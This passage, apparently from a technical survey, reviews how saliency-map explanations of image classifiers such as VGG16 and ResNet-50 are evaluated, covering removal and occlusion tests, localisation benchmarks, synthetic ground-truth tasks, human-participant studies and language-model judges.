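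Removing only a small part of the photograph does less damage, and this is what an occlusion map does at every position. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as a standard for judging other methods. They compared the maps on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of everyday scenes, and averaged the rank correlations:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
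| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the existing methods. But all of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.26 means that one ranking accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. This may be partly because covering one piece of empty sky or another hardly changes the score, so the order of such places is largely arbitrary, and even a good map would often get it wrong.

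Occlusion, the standard in this comparison, is itself a saliency method. Its maps depend on the size and colour of the square and miss duplicated evidence, so a perfect correlation would show only that Grad-CAM is a substitute for occlusion that needs less computation and has the same faults. Selvaraju and colleagues don't name the network they used for this comparison, and at least the correlation for CAM can't come from an unmodified VGG16.

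The benchmark by Hesse and colleagues is a more careful version of the same idea. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, set one patch at a time to zero, and record how far the logit falls. They then add up the map's scores within each patch and calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops. With only four patches, the logit might fall by 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 while the map's sums are 30, 40, 10 and 5. The top two patches are in the wrong order in the map, so the correlation is 0.8. The final score is the average correlation over all ImageNet validation photographs.

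They first train the network a little further on photographs, half of which have one random patch set to zero, so that blank patches are no longer unfamiliar to it. Since the patches are chosen at random, their position is unrelated to the class, and all the saliency methods can be tested on the same adapted network.

This training changed VGG16 little. Its accuracy on intact photographs went from 71.6% to 72.1%, and the probability it gave to the correct class moved by 0.028 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between VGG16 and ResNet-50. On photographs missing the patch whose removal did the most harm, the training raised accuracy from 36.4% to 46.3%. VGG16's unfamiliarity with blank patches therefore probably caused about a quarter of the original drop, though the network may also have learned to use the remaining patches better.

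Hesse and colleagues give exact scores only for ResNet-50:

| Method | Before adapting the network | After adapting it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-pixel baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM clearly led before the network was adapted but came slightly behind integrated gradients afterwards, so part of its lead seems to have come from how the unadapted network reacted to blank patches. Integrated gradients also did better with signed scores than with absolute ones (0.196 against 0.111 for the zero baseline), which makes sense because the test depends on whether each patch raises or lowers the logit. Squared SmoothGrad had greatly improved the results of integrated gradients in ROAR, but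 here it reduced their score to 0.075.

The methods generally scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and their ranking was fairly similar on both networks. Maps of the logit also did better than maps of the probability, as expected when the test measures changes in the logit.

Adapting and testing the network with random or blurred patches instead of zeros gave almost the same ranking of methods in this test, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. But each of the 16 patches is 56 pixels wide, so the test can't show whether a map marks the right part of a dog's face. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare.

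An occlusion map made with the same patches on the same network would get a perfect score by definition. The test therefore still measures agreement with occlusion, although on a network adapted to occlusion. BagNet, which was designed to classify photographs from small local features, got the highest score in the study, 0.797. Removing one patch of an image has little effect on the evidence BagNet gets from the others, so deleting patches one at a time describes its behavior unusually well.

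If a photograph shows two identical dogs, deleting a single patch may barely change the network's output, because the other dog is still visible. Occlusion maps have the same problem. A map that highlights both dogs could therefore get a low score. Removing patches one after another, as pixel flipping does, would eventually cover both dogs, but it would also produce photographs with many holes. Hesse and colleagues adapted the network only to photographs with one hole.

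## Tests against a known answer

Removal tests evaluate a map by measuring how the network's output changes when pixels are removed. Other tests use images for which experimenters already know what the map should highlight. For ordinary photographs, they usually substitute the recorded location of each object for this knowledge. Artificial images give them more control because they can determine what information the network is able to use.

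### Pointing at the object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game along with excitation backpropagation. The software makes a map for an object known to be in the photograph and finds the map's highest point. If that point lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it, the map scores a hit. The result is the percentage of hits for each kind of object, averaged over all kinds. The software receives the object's label, so the network need not have recognised the object.

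The main version of the test uses 4,952 test photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, in which people have drawn a box around every object. A second version uses about 40,000 photographs from COCO, which has more crowded scenes and exact outlines of the objects. Zhang and colleagues report separate results for a difficult subset, in which the named kind of object covers less than a quarter of the photograph and at least one other kind is present.

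Fong and colleagues ran the game on nine ways of choosing a point. Each cell gives the percentage of hits for all photographs and then for the difficult ones:

| Method | VGG16, VOC 2007 | VGG16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 |
| DeconvNet | 67.5 / 44.2 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 68.6 / 44.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 |
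| Vanilla gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on VOC without using a network, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. DeconvNet scores slightly lower than that on VGG16. Guided backpropagation scores 75.9%, although its VGG16 maps hardly depend on the class. It can do this because a map that highlights the only large object in a photograph is correct even if it ignores the class. The difficult photographs are a better test of class sensitivity. On those, guided backpropagation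 scores 13.5 points below contrastive excitation backpropagation, compared with 4 points below on the full set.

The three best methods on VGG16 are within 1.4 points of one another on VOC, and their order changes with the dataset and the network. Grad-CAM scores highest on COCO. On ResNet-50, contrastive excitation backpropagation rises from 79.9% to 90.7% and ranks first, while RISE's score hardly changes.

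Small leads may also come from adjustments to the test. Extremal perturbations produce masks whose values are nearly all zero or one, so the masks have no single highest point. Fong and colleagues therefore added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum, and they used smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller. In their original experiment, Zhang and colleagues used an improved version of DeconvNet and blurred its maps slightly. It got 75.5% on VGG16, 8 points more than in the table.

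The pointing game only tests objects that are in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues modified it to include absent objects. They made maps for a network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if the highest score in its map was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent object counted as a hit. In this version, with GoogLeNet on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and contrastive excitation backpropagation scored 60.30%.

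### Drawing a box around it

A stricter test of location asks for the whole object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map that had at least 15% of its highest score, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the ImageNet contest, a box is correct if the label is right and the overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. The error rates for VGG16's top label were:

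| Method | Box error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% |
| CAM, on a modified and retrained VGG16 | 57.20% |
| Vanilla gradient | 61.12% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 70.92% |

These figures understate the quality of the maps, because VGG16's top label was wrong for 30.38% of the photographs, and each of those counts as an error however accurate the box is. Among the correctly labeled photographs, Grad-CAM's box was correct for about 62% and the gradient's for about 56%. The gradient's result also benefited from GrabCut, a program that separates objects from their backgrounds.

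On VGG16, contrastive excitation backpropagation is better than the gradient at pointing to objects but much worse at drawing boxes around them. Zhang and colleagues found the same thing on GoogLeNet, where the contrastive version had a box error of 57.0% and the ordinary version 38.7%. They explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. If that part is a dog's head, the map's highest point falls on the dog, but a box around the head is too small.

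When Selvaraju and colleagues used guided backpropagation's ReLU rule inside Grad-CAM, the box error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14% in a simpler version of the test, but the maps became less class-sensitive. The box test rarely detects this loss of sensitivity because most ImageNet photographs contain only one kind of object.

### Why finding the object is not enough

An object detector that never used VGG16 could score highest on both of these tests, even though its maps would explain nothing about VGG16. A map can also score a hit by peaking on the wrong part of the object, such as a dog's back when the network recognised the dog by its muzzle.

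A map that misses the object may still be correct, since networks also use an object's surroundings. Zhang and colleagues count a "sink" map that peaks on the faucet and a "skis" map that peaks on the ski poles as failures, but both would be right if the network had learned to rely on objects that often appear together. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) raise this objection to box tests in general.

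As tests of faithfulness, location tests therefore need some further evidence that the network relied on the object.

### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

Rao and colleagues tested saliency maps by controlling the connections in the network. They started from an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and makes a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the cell showing that class. If the positive values in the four cells add up to 60, 20, 10 and 10, and the first cell shows that class, the score is 0.6. A uniform map scores 0.25.

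The correct answer in this test is still uncertain, because the network sees the whole grid. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, the second dog's fur may raise the first breed's logit. Rao and colleagues therefore passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each cell its own copy of the layers that compute the class scores. The other three cells then could not affect the logit being explained, so any importance a method assigned to them was an error. The researchers also put another photograph of the same class in the cell diagonally opposite the correct one, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class whether or not the network used it.

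The test used 2,000 maps from each method for each kind of grid, on VGG11, a shallower version of VGG16, and on ResNet-18. Vanilla gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and gradient times input were nearly perfect on the disconnected grids. This is weak evidence of their quality, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero and these methods could hardly fail. On the ordinary grids, their positive scores at the input pixels were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.

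Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grids, but on the disconnected ones it highlighted both photographs of the class. This happened because it gives each feature map a single weight, which is also why it highlighted the blind strip of the modified VGG16. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM made the same mistake, while Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately, did not. RISE did poorly on every kind of grid, perhaps partly because Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks rather than the 4,000 that its inventors used for VGG16.

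Rao and colleagues also questioned whether comparisons between Grad-CAM and other methods were fair. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last convolution, whereas a pixel-level gradient map explains the entire network. When they applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the last convolutional layer too, both did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary grids. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in finding objects seems to come from where it is applied rather than from how it calculates the scores.

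In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) repeated the tests on VGG19, ResNet-152 and several other networks, with similar results. They also tested LRP, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in nearly all the convolutional layers. LRP localised better than any other method, but its performance depended strongly on how much extra weight the rules gave to positive contributions.

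LRP's success is less surprising given the randomization tests on VGG16, in which a similar mixture of rules changed mainly the brightness of whole regions. A grid test measures that same brightness. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show whether the scores within the right cell are correct, so it would not detect if LRP or any other method highlighted the wrong part of the dog.

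### Pasted objects

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) controlled the training data by cutting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasting them at random places into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting 100,000 images paired each kind of object with each kind of scene equally often. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

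Before testing any maps, they checked that the networks had learned what they were supposed to:

| Images shown | Accuracy in naming the object | Accuracy in naming the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing is about 10% accurate. A dog therefore affects the first network's output far more than the second's, and a good method should give the dog's pixels much higher scores for the first network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the saliency methods. Guided backpropagation showed little difference, and the dog's edges stayed visible in its maps.

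In a finer-grained version of the test, Yang and Kim pasted dogs into all the training images of some scenes but not others. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog from test images lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had dogs, removing the dog made almost no difference (95% and 93%), because it no longer distinguished one scene from another. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy, while the other saliency methods' scores changed much less.

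Another test checked for false positives in the saliency maps of the network that classifies scenes. A pasted dog helps this network less than the scenery it covers, so the map should give that area a lower score when the dog is present than when it is absent. Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient passed this test most often. The vanilla gradient had done poorly at distinguishing the two networks, so its ranking depended on which kind of error the test measured.

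Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left all the logits nearly unchanged. Apart from Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient, most methods gave the dog's patch a much higher score in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim regard these scores as false positives, but unchanged logits do not prove that the dog had no effect. It might have added 3 to a logit through some units and subtracted 3 through others. A method that divides up the logit could then correctly report both contributions, but the dog would look important because Yang and Kim kept only positive scores.

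### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023), an earlier benchmark from Hesse's group, replaces photographs with computer-drawn birds. It has 50 invented species, 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can redraw it with any of these parts removed. Researchers can then remove the beak, for example, and compare the drop in the class score with the share of the map's total score that lay on the beak.

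*FunnyBirds* removes a part, such as the beak, by redrawing the bird without it, which leaves no grey hole in the image. Hesse and colleagues count it among the tests that avoid out-of-distribution images, because training prepares the network for missing parts. Removing a part also doesn't change the correct answer, because no incomplete bird belongs to another species.

The test measures which parts matter, and its results are easy to understand. But it cannot detect errors inside a part, and like occlusion, it misses duplicated evidence because it deletes one part at a time.

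### Planted shortcuts

People often want a saliency map to show when a network has learned a shortcut, a clue that works on the training images but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers can test whether a map does this by planting a shortcut themselves.

A watermark added to the images provides a known answer only if the network uses it. If a watermark appears on every picture of a dog, the network may still recognise dogs by their ears. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this by reassigning the training labels so that the original contents of an image no longer predict them well, then adding a watermark or other mark that does. If there are two classes and the labels are reassigned by coin flip, a network that does not use the watermark will be right about half the time on new images, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. The saliency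 map should therefore highlight the pixels that the watermark changed.

The known answer can be incomplete. If only one of two classes has a watermark, the evidence for the other class is that the watermark is missing, and it isn't obvious which pixels in the saliency map should be bright.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut in the background. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It then classified pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, which confirms that it had learned to use the backgrounds. (It doesn't show that the network ignored the animals when they were present.)

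They also showed people the maps and asked them to rate how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People rated the normal network appropriately. Their ratings of the network with the shortcut varied widely, and they rejected it less firmly than networks with other faults. A map that highlights the sky around a bird may be accurate, but the viewer still has to decide that the network's reliance on the sky is a problem.

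Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder still. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), also led by Adebayo, notes that earlier successes mostly involved shortcuts the researchers already knew about or suspected. It found that the methods struggled to reveal unexpected shortcuts and could also suggest a shortcut in networks that had not learned one.

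A saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If all the pictures of one class were slightly blurred, the network could identify the class by the blur, which covers the whole picture. The map might still highlight the animal, because blur is easiest to detect along its edges. A viewer who had never thought of blur would assume that the network was recognizing the animal. Someone who suspected blur could sharpen a picture and check whether the prediction changed.

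*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. The two papers need not contradict each other, because maps of a faulty network may differ measurably from those of a sound one without a person noticing, particularly if that person has no sound network for comparison.

### The doctor and the nurse

Selvaraju and colleagues describe an accidental shortcut in VGG16. They retrained the network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the same search engine, but scored only 82% on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

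They added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90% on a test set they describe as more balanced. In the examples they show, the new maps highlight white coats, a stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

This is good evidence that Grad-CAM can help researchers find a real problem. The mistakes and the imbalance in the training data both suggest a gender bias, independently of the maps, and correcting the imbalance helped. The result is weaker evidence that the maps were accurate, because more varied training data might have raised the accuracy even if the first network had used something else, such as differences between the men's and women's clothes. Covering the faces in the test images and measuring how the predictions changed would have tested the maps more directly.

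The case also doesn't show that the maps were necessary. Anyone could have found the same pattern by sorting the mistakes by gender or counting the men and women in the training images. The shortcut was also easy to recognise, since the stereotype is familiar and faces are easy to see in a heat map. We can't tell from one success how often researchers looked at such maps and missed a shortcut, or how often a map led them to look for a shortcut that did not exist.

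### From artificial tasks to photographs

Experimenters get a known answer by making the task simpler or stranger than ordinary classification. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that its entirely synthetic setting may look primitive beside real photographs, but recommends it as a laboratory check before a method is used. Similarly, Yang and Kim cannot promise that a method that passes their test will be right about natural images, but they expect one that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too.

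A failure on an artificial test is better evidence that a method will fail on ordinary photographs when the cause of the failure is known. Grad-CAM highlights disconnected photographs because it gives each feature map a single weight. It does the same calculation on an ordinary photograph, so the cause of the error is still present, although the size of the error may differ because an unmodified VGG16 doesn't cut off whole regions. If the cause is unknown, the failure may be due to the artificial task. For example, a method might do badly on computer-drawn birds because their large areas of flat colour are unlike anything in a photograph.

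Rankings carry over less reliably. Hesse and colleagues published scores for the same 19 methods on *FunnyBirds* and on ImageNet photographs, where they deleted one patch at a time. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.67, so they agree broadly but not in detail. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline came first on *FunnyBirds* but fifth on the photographs, where the version with a baseline of random pixels did best. RISE fell from second to seventh, and the vanilla gradient with absolute values rose from fifteenth to eighth. Someone who used the *FunnyBirds* ranking to choose a method for photographs would have avoided the worst methods but probably missed the best one.

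## Studies with human participants

Researchers make saliency maps for people to look at, so some test the maps by giving people tasks. What a study can show depends on the task. Participants must have learned something about the network to predict how VGG16 will classify the next image, but they can pick the nicer of two maps just by judging how the maps look.

### Picking the better map

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on an off-the-shelf VGG16. They used 250 ImageNet photographs from five classes that the network recognises especially well. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning saw each photograph with its class and both maps, but did not know which method had made which map. They chose the map that best described the object, or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, split according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ got 109.69 points, Grad-CAM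 got 56.08, and "same" got 84.23.

The paper concludes that Grad-CAM++ gives people more trust in the network. But participants were asked about the object and could answer without thinking about VGG16. They would probably have preferred a hand-drawn outline of the object to either map. The task therefore measures plausibility. Because Grad-CAM++ leaves out negative gradients, its maps can cover more of the object, and people may have preferred them for that reason.

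Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, ran a similar study with ten people, 250 photographs and six maps of VGG16 for each. SS-CAM is a version of Score-CAM that averages over noisy copies, with the noise added either to the feature maps or to the input. The paper also reports a removal test on 2,000 photographs, which measured how far VGG16's confidence fell when it saw only what the map highlighted:

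| Method | Share of people's choices | Average drop in confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SS-CAM, noise on the input | 20.60% | 90.17% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 16.84% | 90.92% |
| Score-CAM | 14.92% | 90.07% |
| SS-CAM, noise on the feature maps | 14.60% | 89.01% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.44% | 89.76% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.76% | 89.69% |

(The remaining 8.84% of answers were "not sure".)

People chose the most popular map twice as often as Grad-CAM's, but the two scored almost the same on the removal test, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead. The two most popular methods had the two largest drops. These differences are too small to show that people prefer worse maps, but they don't suggest that more popular maps are more faithful either. The 2,500 choices came from only ten people, so one person with unusual taste could shift every figure in the middle column.

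### Recognising the class and the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which object in a photograph a map depicted. They retrained VGG16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on PASCAL VOC 2007 and chose photographs that contained exactly two kinds of labelled object, such as a horse and a person. Then they made a map for one of the two and asked 43 crowd workers to say which one. The test covered 90 combinations of photograph and class, with nine answers for each map.

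Workers named the right class 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. Multiplying DeconvNet's maps by Grad-CAM's also raised the workers' accuracy, from 53.33% to about 61%.

The question suggests that workers chose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A method that produced the same map for both classes would also score 50%, because a worker who gave the same answer to both maps would be right about one of them. Guided backpropagation's 44.44% could then be below 50% by chance, since a score based on 90 combinations can be off by several points. If workers could also answer "neither", however, guessing would score less than 50%. The gap of about 17 points between the two methods doesn't depend on what guessing would score. Even so, workers misread nearly four in ten of the Guided Grad-CAM maps.

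In a second study, 54 workers compared VGG16 with AlexNet. They saw one map from each network for a photograph that both had labelled correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Guided Grad-CAM did best in both studies, although it fails the randomization tests. In the first study, the workers needed only the choice of region, which comes from Grad-CAM, while the randomization tests mostly measured the outlines, which come from guided backpropagation. Suppose guided backpropagation gives the outlines of a horse and its rider a score of 0.8 each, whichever class it explains. If Grad-CAM scores the horse 1.0 and the rider 0.1 for "horse", the products are 0.8 and 0.08, so the worker sees a horse. For "person", Grad-CAM's scores are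 reversed and the worker sees a rider. If random weights in the last layers make Grad-CAM score both 0.5, both products are 0.4, and after rescaling the map still shows crisp outlines of a horse and a rider.

The second study is harder to reconcile with those tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concludes that methods that fail them are inadequate for debugging a model, and telling a good network from a worse one is a similar task. But guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, and its maps of VGG16 hardly depend on the fully connected layers. The workers may have been reacting to how the maps looked. VGG16's first filters are 3 pixels wide and AlexNet's are 11, which could make VGG16's maps look finer whatever either network had learned. A useful control would be a VGG16 with random fully connected layers. Its predictions would be worthless, but its guided backpropagation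 maps would look nearly the same, so if workers also rated it above AlexNet, they would be judging the maps' appearance.

When researchers know roughly which evidence a network uses, they can check whether people read it correctly from the saliency map. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this with 50 crowd workers, using networks for which the more important of two concepts was approximately known. Each worker did six tasks, which covered three kinds of object and two saliency methods. Each task showed four photographs with their maps. The maps conveyed the right concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were very confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one.

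### Predicting the network's answer

If people can learn how a network works from saliency maps, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new photograph. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, using a VGG16 retrained on PASCAL VOC. Their 64 participants all had a technical background. Each participant was given 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in half of them and a horse in the other half. For each prediction, they could see 12 similar training photographs and whether the network had been right about each.

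Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these 12 examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, because the map might have given the answer away. People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly (about 8.5 out of 14), compared with 55.1% (about 7.7) for people without them. Random guessing would average 7 correct answers. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing people the network's scores for the examples made no significant difference.

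Participants overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases. It was right in 42.9%, because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the participants who saw maps. If so, those without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and nearly all of the maps' benefit was in predicting the network's mistakes. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about individual kinds of outcome.

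The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Maps could therefore draw attention away from contrast or lighting, even when these cause a mistake.

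The comparison group saw no maps, so the small benefit may have come from what the LRP maps showed about VGG16, or merely from drawing attention to the animal.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included a control for this. Their 1,150 participants learned from photographs shown with a classifier's predictions, and then predicted its answers for new photographs without any maps. During the learning phase, some people saw a saliency map, some saw no map, and some saw a map of what stands out in the photograph, computed without the classifier. There were three tasks:

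- a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background
- a classifier of leaves, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart
- a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong

The table gives people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of those who saw no map, averaged over three sessions:

| Map seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
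| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky task, people who had learned with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers by the last session, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The map made without the classifier didn't help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn something true about a network from saliency maps.

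On the ImageNet task, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score of all. The likely reason is that the location of the evidence gives away a classifier that relies on the background, but doesn't explain why a classifier confuses two similar objects. (The paper names SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although a simple average of the three columns puts Grad-CAM slightly ahead, at 1.11 to 1.09.)

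### Catching the network's mistakes

In practice, people often see a prediction and have to decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people. The network was ResNet-34. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of help. Some got a Grad-CAM map and some an extremal perturbation map. Others got a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using ResNet-34's predictions, or the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. (A pilot study had ruled out vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP because their maps were too noisy to be useful.)

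A third of the photographs were ones that the network had labelled correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third had been altered to fool it. People judged this share of the labels correctly:

| Help, in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
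| Three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, but they did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either extremal perturbations or similar photographs than with no help.

The maps look better if the altered photographs are left out and the others are weighted by how common they are. By this measure, ResNet-34 alone, accepting or rejecting its own labels by a confidence threshold, was correct on 80.79% of the ImageNet photographs. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people who also saw maps scored roughly 2 to 4 percentage points higher. But people also improved with the map of the eye-catching object, which contains nothing about why ResNet-34 chose its label. The other maps may also have helped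 mostly by pointing people to the object. With dog breeds, people did worse than the network alone, with or without maps.

*HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. In one task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The study found that explanations made people trust even wrong predictions and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A Grad-CAM map for a wrong class still highlights some part of the photograph, and people are good at finding a reason why that part might matter.

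The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that most studies of saliency maps compared them only with giving no explanation. In studies that compared them with other kinds of explanation, the maps usually did worse. One study in the review found that showing people the network's scores helped them agree with its predictions more when its confidence was higher, but showing them saliency maps did not. Maps designed for a particular application did better than standard ones. Standard maps also did poorly in the 2025 study by Labarta and colleagues, in which people judged predictions with accuracy close to chance.

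### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether maps with better automatic scores helped people more. They scored the maps with the pointing game and two measures of a map's overlap with the box around the object. All three scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the labels.

This may be partly because the boxes belong to the true class, so the researchers could score maps only for correct predictions, whereas people need the most help with wrong ones. For example, the program that finds eye-catching objects was built to highlight the main object, which raises all three scores, but it gave people no advantage when many of the predictions were wrong.

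This comparison left out removal tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness. Colin and colleagues included faithfulness scores, but none of them predicted when a method would help people. The visual complexity of a map and the difficulty of telling which feature it indicated predicted the failures better.

Neither result proves that the automatic scores are wrong about faithfulness. A map can accurately show what a network uses and still be too complicated to learn from. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of handing someone all the network's parameters, which would be completely faithful but useless. A simple but unfaithful map could also help with a particular task by drawing attention to the object. The results do show that a map for human users shouldn't be chosen by its automatic score alone.

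### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask language models for ratings instead. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, usefulness for decisions and faithfulness. It rated each explanation from the point of view of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an ordinary user. The explanations came from methods including LIME and SHAP and were for models that use tables of data, so the study doesn't show how well a language model would judge heat maps.

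To check GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated explanations of the prediction for one telephone customer. The main comparison paired the average ratings from people and GPT-5.4 for four explanations on eight qualities, which gives 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.693, but much of it could come from differences between the qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both find explanations clear but not very useful for decisions, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

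For each quality, there were only four explanations to rank. The correlation between GPT-5.4's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.894 for usefulness in decisions, where GPT-5.4 nearly reversed the human order. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.8, but two random orderings of four items agree at least that well one time in six.

The study also found that GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with the results of a removal test (−0.127), but correlated strongly with how stable the explanations were (up to 0.749). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this may partly be because SHAP's explanations were both more stable and rated higher than LIME's. The prompt told GPT-5.4 which method had produced each explanation, so SHAP's reputation may also have influenced its ratings.

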